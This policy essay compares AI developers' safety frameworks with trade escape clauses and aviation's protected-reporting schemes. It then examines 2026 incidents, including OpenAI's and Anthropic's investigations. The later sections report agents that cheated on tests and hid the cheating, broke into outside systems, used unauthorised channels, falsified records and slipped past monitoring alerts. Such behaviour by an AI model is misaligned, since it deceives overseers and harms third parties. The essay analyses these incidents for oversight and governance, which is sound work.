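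- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, singled out the clause when it appeared. The April 2025 wording may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, although the company's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version on 1 September.

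In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This approach was looser than OpenAI's, which included a list of conditions.

Anthropic's clauses mostly call for strengthening its safeguards in response to competitors, rather than weakening them. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that its catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay its own models until it can. If a single competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models.

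The first of these promises is weak because it holds only if all competitors with such models meet the standard, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If four rivals have such models and each independently has a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four do is only about 66%. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. Anthropic also makes it harder for itself to use rivals as an excuse. If a major reason for proceeding is that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must publish a comparison with its competitors.

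There is a decent case for matching clauses. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price gives competitors less reason to cut theirs, since they would win few customers by doing so. Similarly, a developer that expects its rivals to match it can't count on the payoff of 5 for long. A written clause also reduces confusion, because rivals who see OpenAI relax a safeguard under announced conditions have less reason to think it is cheating. Without a written clause, people can disagree about whether an exception was there all along. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post about Anthropic's rewritten policy, argued that it would have been odd to read an early promise to delay "if needed" as containing an unstated exception for cases where others did not delay.

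But the clauses can also spread a breach to companies that would otherwise have ignored it. They commit a developer to consider tit for tat, so they are also vulnerable to mistakes. OpenAI's first condition helps by requiring the company to check before it reacts. Its condition about overall risk is weaker. Once a rival has released an unguarded model, each further one may add little risk, so every developer can conclude that its own contribution isn't meaningful. If ten of them each add 2% to the risk, the total increase is no longer small. Staying "more protective" than the rival also does little to limit risk if the rival has almost no protection. If every company starts at 8 on a ten-point scale of protection and one falls to 2, the others could all drop to 3 and still meet the condition.

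OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions hold. The same problem arises with disputed readings of its framework, but a wrong judgment about the conditions would give its competitors grounds to invoke their own clauses.

### What trade treaties do differently

Governments have long used a related device, the escape clause, in trade agreements. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a country raise tariffs above the level it promised when a surge in imports threatens serious injury to a domestic industry. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), by B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, explains why. Governments sign trade agreements without knowing how hard their own industries will later press them for protection. If an agreement allowed no exceptions, a government under extreme pressure would break it altogether, and some governments would never sign.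 An escape clause lets a government depart from its commitments temporarily and then return to them.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government that temporarily departs from a trade agreement has to accept a penalty. Without one, governments would depart all the time and the agreement would mean little, but if the penalty were too severe, they would go back to breaking the treaty. The right penalty makes departure worthwhile only under exceptional pressure, and accepting it shows the government's partners that it intends to return. WTO rules limit these emergency tariffs to four years at first and eight in total, and the affected exporting countries can eventually claim compensation or raise tariffs of their own. Outsiders can also judge whether the reason for the tariffs was good enough. The United States imposed steel tariffs under these rules in 2002 and withdrew them in December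 2003, after the WTO had ruled against them and the European Union had prepared to retaliate.

OpenAI's clause sets conditions for leaving the old standard, but it has no time limit and doesn't specify when the company must return. The only penalty for using the clause is the embarrassment of a public announcement. An expiry date would help, with the old safeguards returning automatically unless OpenAI proved again that leaving them was justified.

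Charging a fee for breaking a rule can help separate real excuses from false ones. In trade, governments under severe pressure find the fee worth paying, while those that just want higher tariffs do not. But in the prisoner's dilemma table, the developer with the better excuse gains less from dropping the safeguard. It gains 1 if its rival has already dropped the safeguard (1 instead of 0), compared with 2 for a developer that cheats while its rival keeps it (5 instead of 3). A fee of 1.5 would therefore stop the developer with the better excuse and still let the cheat profit. Before a fee could help, someone outside the company would have to confirm that the rival really had dropped its safeguards.

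### Does one breach bring down the rest?

The argument that one breach will lead to general collapse assumes that rivals see the breach, believe it was deliberate, can respond only by breaking the norm themselves, and cannot restore cooperation afterward. A chain of retaliation can occur only if the first three assumptions hold, and it becomes permanent only if the fourth does too.

Rivals must see a breach before they can respond to it by ending their own cooperation, but often they don't. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's missing filters and xAI's high dishonesty score only because the companies published them. If rivals retaliate only against what they can see, they penalise openness. Breaches go unseen most often where developers are secretive, and this does nothing to make the public safer.

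**Rivals believe the breach was deliberate.** Whether they do depends on the kind of breach. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into other companies' systems, its competitors' employees did not treat the incident as a bid for advantage. By 30 July, Axios reported, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Employees don't decide what their companies do, and an accident that alarms the company responsible is easier to forgive than a missing report. Still, the petition shows that a serious failure can make rivals more willing to cooperate if they conclude that the same thing could happen to them.

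**They can respond only in kind.** This is the weakest premise. It is true by definition in the textbook game, but real developers also compete for staff, customers and reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Amodei has a stake in this claim, and he grants that competition toward lower standards is "very real". The method also won't work on a company that doesn't want the same recruits. But it gives developers a way to put pressure on a rival while keeping their own safeguards.

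The best evidence that one breach can lead others to stop cooperating is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, although its chief scientist blamed competition in general and not any particular breach. Gallagher predicts that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". That could happen even if every company fully followed its own policy, so preventing breaches from spreading would not be enough to stop it.

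After a breach, developers can discuss how to resume cooperation, whereas two tit-for-tat players get stuck because they can't talk to each other. Developers discussed slowing down and working together in the second half of 2026. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reported that Altman told staff in August that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other companies. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. These moves suggest that some developers are willing to go first.

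Two obstacles remain. The first is legal. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and the Free Press Journal notes that an industry-wide agreement could run into antitrust law. Green and Porter's firms were colluding, which is what that law exists to prevent. The second is that developers need to agree on what they are returning to. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time models pass an agreed threshold. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org, points out that OpenAI has specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Until developers settle both, two of them could each believe they had returned to the agreement and accuse the other of breaking it.

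## Protected reporting: how aviation learns from errors without excusing everything

A developer may be tempted to hide an error because admitting it gives rivals and critics something to act on, and staying quiet may let it avoid the consequences. Pilots and airlines face the same temptation. Aviation addresses it with protected reporting, a rule that spares people some or all of the punishment for their own errors if they report them promptly.

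The American version grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew, approaching Dulles Airport outside Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the details to pilots at other airlines.

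### A pilot's report to NASA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in August the FAA arranged for NASA, which doesn't police pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), she can report this to NASA on paper or online, as can controllers, mechanics, flight attendants or anybody else. One strip of the form carries her name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident, and if so, sends it to the authorities with her name on it. Otherwise, NASA can use the strip to contact her with questions. It then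 date-stamps the strip, returns it to her without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify her or the other people in the report. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using any of this information against her, except in reports about crimes and accidents.

The FAA may still hear about the incident from somewhere else, such as an air traffic controller, and find that she broke a rule. She can then produce her stamped strip. The FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

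- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the incident involved no crime or accident and did not show that she lacked the competence to fly;
- the FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she noticed it or should have noticed it.

The finding that the pilot broke the rule still stands and bars her from another waiver for five years, so she can't keep breaking rules and avoiding penalties by filing reports.

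### Reports that the regulator sees

After NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, nobody can identify her for retraining. A second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), allows retraining by giving up some anonymity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an airline signs an agreement with the FAA and, usually, a union. Employees send their reports to a manager at the airline, who passes them to a committee of one management representative, one employee representative and one FAA inspector.

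The committee investigates, decides whether to accept the report and chooses a remedy, such as extra training. It works by consensus, so each member must find the decision acceptable, though not necessarily ideal. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report. Once the committee has accepted a report and the employee has completed any remedy, the FAA takes no action, and the airline can't use the report to discipline her. If she doesn't complete assigned training, she loses this protection.

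The committee must reject reports of reckless conduct, which the FAA defines as "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety". It must also reject reports of rules that employees knowingly broke, with a narrow exception for emergencies in flight. Finally, it must reject reports involving crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsehood, and the FAA can use the whole of these reports as evidence. If the committee rejects a report for recklessness alone, the FAA may use only the basic facts of the event to start its own investigation. If a report names a colleague, the committee can invite him to file one too, and it refers his conduct to the FAA if he doesn't, which gives him a reason to report honestly.

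Companies have their own scheme, which is the closest model for an AI developer. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) lets an airline or repair station escape a fine if it meets five conditions:

- it tells the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and before the FAA finds out another way;
- the violation was neither reckless nor intentional;
- the violation raises no reasonable doubt about whether the company is qualified to operate;
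- the company stopped the offending conduct as soon as it discovered it;
- it has a plan, acceptable to the FAA, to prevent the violation from happening again, including a later audit of whether the plan worked.

A company takes a risk by coming forward, because the FAA can reject its disclosure and then use the entire document as evidence. The third condition gives the FAA particular discretion. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* calls this condition the FAA's "ace in the hole" because the agency can refuse the deal and shut a company down by questioning its qualifications.

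The deadline is strict by AI standards. Anthropic disclosed its missing filters about four months after they were back on, and an airline that waited that long to tell the FAA about a fault would have lost its protection. However, anyone can read Anthropic's disclosure, unlike the company disclosures that the FAA keeps confidential.

### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

Reports of small errors can stay confidential, but a crash needs a public explanation. ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, maintains the rules for providing one in *Annex 13* (2024) to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation. Under *Annex 13*, the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Each country must assign investigations to a body independent of its aviation regulator. In the United States this is the National Transportation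 Safety Board, which can criticise the regulator, the FAA, as freely as it criticises an airline.

Investigators must have access to all the evidence without delay. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, gives the timetable: a preliminary report within 30 days, a public final report within 12 months, and an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

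Courts can still assign blame, but they have to do it in separate proceedings. Annex 13 protects cockpit recordings, witness statements, investigators' opinions and draft reports. A country may release these for another purpose, such as a trial, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to the current investigation and future ones. If a mechanic's statement to investigators can convict him, the next mechanic will say nothing. The final report is public, but American law goes further than the annex and bars lawyers from using any part of the Board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages, so they have to prove fault from other evidence.

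Governments don't always respect this separation. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the most common cause of late or missing final reports is a parallel criminal or judicial proceeding, because some countries suspend the safety investigation until the criminal one ends. Some governments also have a stake in what the investigation finds. In March 2026 ICAO adopted guidance for such conflicts of interest, which says a country could hand the investigation to another state or invite outside observers. The changes apply from November 2028.

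### Where to draw the line: just culture

All these schemes need a way to tell a forgivable error from an unforgivable one. Under the usual approach, which safety specialists call just culture, an organisation doesn't punish people for errors that are reasonable given their training and experience, but it does punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. The idea predates the term, and a slide by the British union Prospect quotes a 1940 notice about production of the Hurricane fighter: "A fault revealed voluntarily will be treated leniently". Workers who concealed a fault could expect "serious consequences".

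David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought the idea from aviation into hospitals, divides conduct into three classes in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). A driver who drifts over the speed limit without noticing has made an honest error. A nurse who stops checking patients' identities because she thinks she knows them has fallen into a risky habit, which Marx calls at-risk behaviour. A drunk driver is reckless, because he chooses to endanger others. The usual responses are to console people who make honest errors, coach those with risky habits and punish those who are reckless. Marx judges the choice and ignores the outcome, so he thinks a drunk driver who gets home safely deserves the same treatment as one who crashes.

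Surgery provides a hard case. Before an operation, the team is supposed to take a "time-out" to confirm the patient, the procedure and the part of the body. Suppose a surgeon knowingly skips it on a busy morning. He has never operated on the wrong site, and nothing goes wrong this time. Because he chose to skip it, this isn't an honest error. For Marx, whether it is a risky habit or recklessness depends largely on the hospital. If the hospital has taught its staff the danger and takes action whenever someone skips the time-out, the surgeon is reckless. If it has ignored the same shortcut for years, he has fallen into a risky habit along with his colleagues and needs coaching.

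This is fair to the surgeon but bad for patients, because the more common a dangerous shortcut becomes, the less anyone can be blamed for it. The substitution test, which hospitals such as University of Utah Health use to sort these cases, has the same weakness. Reviewers ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation, and in a careless hospital the colleague would have.

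The FAA, by contrast, denies ASAP's protection to a pilot who knowingly skips a required check, even if all her colleagues skip it too. This stops the standard from drifting, but it also discourages pilots from reporting shared shortcuts. Marx says hospital staff name such shortcuts as the biggest source of harm, ahead of honest error and recklessness. A legal definition does not settle where the line falls either. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a Lund University thesis on the European Union's reporting law, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect Europeans to agree on where acceptable behaviour ends.

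The FAA's rule is the safer one to apply to AI developers. xAI knew both its limit and its model's score, so the rule would not protect its release, whatever its reasons. Under a substitution test, which considers whether peers would have done the same, each developer that published a safety report weeks late would make the next late report easier to excuse.

### Does protection improve safety?

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, and AIN (2025), an aviation trade publication, put the 2025 average at 11,000 a month. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix the hazards. It says that ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and that the collision-avoidance system on airliners began with ASRS.

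These are NASA's own accounts of its programme, and NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". According to its *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports it receives. The reports can reveal a hazard that nobody had noticed, but they can't show how common it is.

It is harder to show that protection itself makes people report. Soon after ASRS opened, Eric Eisenbraun questioned whether immunity was the vital provision in a law review article, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. NASA built the system to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent from the start, so its record can't be used to separate the contribution of each feature.

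A European law that took effect in November 2015 protected people who reported safety problems and required airlines and other organisations to set up reporting systems. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that yearly reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. But there was no comparison group, air traffic also grew in those years, and most countries did not separate voluntary reports from compulsory ones. The new duties, rather than the protections, could explain much of the increase.

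Studies of ASAP have been narrow. Sandia Laboratories examined the programme in 2000, when, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, it was only a test involving pilots at one airline. The study focused on how the review committee reached its decisions, so it can't show whether the programme prevented accidents.

Even a fall in reports is hard to interpret, because it can mean safer flying or less reporting. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in the programme it runs. The foundation saw a year-on-year decline as encouraging, but planned to check that members weren't suffering from "reporting fatigue". When reports fell earlier that year, AIN thought lower participation was a more likely explanation than better flying, because reports to NASA had stayed high. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year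 Safety Review* (2026) concludes that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much that risk has changed.

The evidence therefore supports protected reporting as a way to find faults, but does not show how many accidents it prevents. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, while all these programmes were running.

### What AI developers would need

Protected reporting in aviation depends on a licensing authority. The FAA can offer to waive a penalty because it can impose one, and pilots who depend on their licences value the offer. Neither AI developers nor their engineers need a licence to train a model. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but for most lesser errors the main risk of coming forward is bad publicity, which no regulator can prevent.

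An engineer who leaves a filter off is more likely to fear her employer than a regulator, so ASAP's ban on using reports for discipline would help her more than NASA's waiver. Employees also need somewhere to complain if the company ignores such a ban. *Just Culture Body*, from Luxembourg's Directorate of Civil Aviation, describes a dedicated body to which aviation staff can take alleged violations of their protection.

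AI has many small incidents to learn from. Misconfigured filters, faulty tests and agents that exceed their instructions are the industry's near misses, and they can reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster. AI systems vary more from company to company than aviation technology does, since rival airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports. TWA's crew could have used the other airline's warning unchanged. One developer's software setting may be irrelevant to another, but any company that uses contractors can learn from a report that a contractor's platform lacked safeguards.

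Anonymity would be harder for AI companies than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, and the details of an incident would often identify the company. A neutral body could still collect reports and publish only the general lesson. It would need to have technical skill and lack the power to punish, which makes government testing institutes better candidates than regulators.

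### Does protection shelter negligent firms?

Critics of protected reporting can point to Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 it told the FAA that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying the aircraft for about another week. Six of them had cracks. After two FAA inspectors took the case to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The transportation secretary appointed an outside team to review the FAA's safety culture. The team made 13 recommendations after 120 days of work, which its members describe in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation (2008).

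Defenders of the programme can reply that the supervisor failed to apply its conditions, which require a company to stop the violation at once. The FAA now requires a senior manager to agree before it accepts or closes a disclosure. Since 2012 the law has also required the agency to check whether a violation with the same root cause has come up before, and the agency can refuse protection if one has.

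But protection does weaken deterrence, even when officials apply it properly. Suppose a company faces a fine of 100 for a fault that has a 10% chance of being discovered. If it stays silent, it pays 10 on average, so it will report the fault only if reporting costs less than 10. Waiving the whole fine makes reporting cheaper than silence, and the regulator learns about the 90% of faults it would have missed. But the expected fine for having a fault also falls from 10 to zero, so the company has less reason to prevent faults. The cost of the required repairs and audits restores some of that incentive, and a company that broke the rule deliberately still faces the full fine.

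The same calculation shows why protected reporting can't replace inspection. If no one could discover a company's faults, it would risk no penalty by staying silent, so even a full waiver would give it no reason to report them. AI developers are closer to that position than airlines are, because outsiders seldom see their internal systems. Offering them leniency would achieve little unless someone could also go in and inspect those systems.

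## How AI developers disclosed and investigated their failures in 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could investigate its own side of the intrusion, but only OpenAI had the records of what its models had done and why. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, OpenAI published more detail than it had to and voluntarily let outside researchers examine some of its records. OpenAI's rivals then had to decide whether to look for similar failures of their own.

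### Eight weeks from the first warning to disclosure

Most of the dates come from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents in the table are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
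| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to shut down and rebuild an internal service that agents have taken over |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
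| 19–20 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI had three chances to prevent the intrusion. On 27 June, its staff correctly traced the alert to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they treated the problem as a security flaw, fixed it and reported it to the software's maker. The leaders handling that incident did not realise how much the agents had been communicating with each other, although another team had seen signs of this in May. Four days after the tests restarted, the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

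### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack and promised further findings. In the same announcement, it invited security teams to apply for access to those models' abilities. This invitation gives some support to the complaint by Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, that the announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

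Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the incident so that the industry could study them (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). Fortune (2026) reported similar demands from AI executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date.

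OpenAI disclosed the facts in stages. On 28 July it added that its models had used other people's login details on four more services. On 5 August its staff revealed at a security conference that the unauthorised activity had begun in May. In the 26 August report, OpenAI acknowledged that employees had noticed some of this activity at the time, and described the 27 June decision.

The report still has gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. She also found the 37-page report notably less technical than Hugging Face's own account, which came out four weeks earlier and included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could safely continue, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.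 The public therefore has a much less detailed account of what the managers did than of what the agents did.

### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI stopped the test that had led to the intrusion and began shutting down the family of models mainly responsible. By 23 July it believed it had finished, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. CrowdStrike was formally assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep an investigator's work confidential in a lawsuit.

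The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work during the pause. The company did not answer when asked when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), although Axios reported that Altman had mentioned a pause in training by the end of July. Without a start date, outsiders can't check how long the pause lasted or what it delayed.

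OpenAI's new escalation rules are easier to assess. OpenAI now uses software to monitor the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and a severe alert pages staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule applied in June, staff would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

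OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after studying the incident closely, and no outsider has confirmed it. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had ignored a correct one in June. The company is working on systems that would automatically end a test if nobody responded to an alert.

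OpenAI said that by 26 August some research had slowly resumed under the new controls, while other work was waiting for further upgrades. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to test its safeguards. OpenAI had also delayed its next model, Astra, which it released in September.

### An outside inquiry on OpenAI's terms

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work in detail. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no fee, but OpenAI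 gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what the agents did;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour, a question that OpenAI asked to add.

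OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The investigators did not examine the warnings in May, OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation and repairs. They also had to leave out how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Those dates excluded a serious part of the incident. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argued that public evidence could not rule out that the agents had set up hidden copies of themselves there. He doubted that they had, but an outside inquiry covering one more week could have looked for such copies.

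OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the deletions they mark in the text. One marked deletion concerns how the company had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the investigators accepted some of them.

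Critics objected that an inquiry on these terms was not truly independent, because OpenAI chose the period it covered, controlled the evidence and could decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident. This objection is strong. Under international air accident rules, an airline can't edit the investigators' report or choose which week they examine. OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, but an outside body could have decided which deletions were necessary.

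Still, the investigators found and corrected a serious problem with their evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about the attack and looked in this set for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI ran a larger check and found about a quarter of the agents it looked for. It had planned for a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and supplied far more records. The investigators estimate that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

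They also changed the public understanding of the motive. OpenAI had announced in July that "all evidence" suggested its models were trying to get the solutions to a test. But many of the agents could already produce the answers, and most broke into Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored so that they could disguise their cheating. This explanation is more worrying because it involves planned deception as well as theft. OpenAI also acknowledged in its 26 August summary that many agents already had the answers.

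The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the records. Because there was so much material to read, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

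### What a root-cause investigation would add

METR had proposed more thorough investigations shortly after OpenAI's first announcement. It wanted developers to keep a systematic log of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 such incidents across several companies in May.

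Under METR's plan, investigators would first establish what the agents did, what safeguards were running and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, and judge whether the developer's planned repairs would remove it. To do this, they would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete records of the incident;
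- interview staff;
- search the training data for similar behaviour.

Ideally, they would also retrain models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind, and it left the search for causes to the company. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have encouraged what they later did at Hugging Face. This finding is more believable than a flattering one because it is uncomfortable for OpenAI to publish. But nobody outside the company has tested its diagnosis or its fixes, and if the diagnosis is incomplete, the fixes may be too.

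### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic urged other developers to run similar checks. According to Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing.

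Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 records but missed some relevant ones. It discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic said in its September follow-up report that the wider search had found no further cases of similar severity.

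Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it thought it was in a simulation. After a longer study, the company concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed one incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs.

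Anthropic also paused some of its work. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted the tests and most of the training, but some high-risk tasks were still awaiting human review or better monitoring software. It also asked outside testers to isolate their tests from the internet by default, check that each task can be solved, tell the model what is off-limits, and stop any run in which the model breaks those limits.

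Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's. The investigation was to run for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR could examine records from outside the incident period. Anthropic's employees could also share confidential information with the investigators.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", a petition by AI company employees for an international way to slow AI development, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The signatories were especially worried about AI systems that automate AI research. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By the end of August, nearly 1,400 people had signed.

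OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, Notebookcheck reported. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had organised it. Encode's general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of OpenAI's own safety framework earlier in the year, so OpenAI was joining a campaign run partly by one of its critics.

The endorsement required little of the two companies. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder noted that they disagreed among themselves. They turned to government because of a prisoner's dilemma in which each company fears slowing down alone. An outside authority could reduce that fear by verifying that every company was slowing down.

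### Cooperation or self-protection?

Self-interest can explain much of what the two companies did. After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies, journalists and state officials were paying attention to AI models that escaped from tests. Anthropic would have looked much worse if someone else had discovered its incidents, and its own announcement was less damaging because OpenAI had already admitted to something more serious. With its largest planned training run on hold, OpenAI would have benefited if its competitors had slowed down too. Some investors accused the leading companies of supporting a slowdown to keep out competition.

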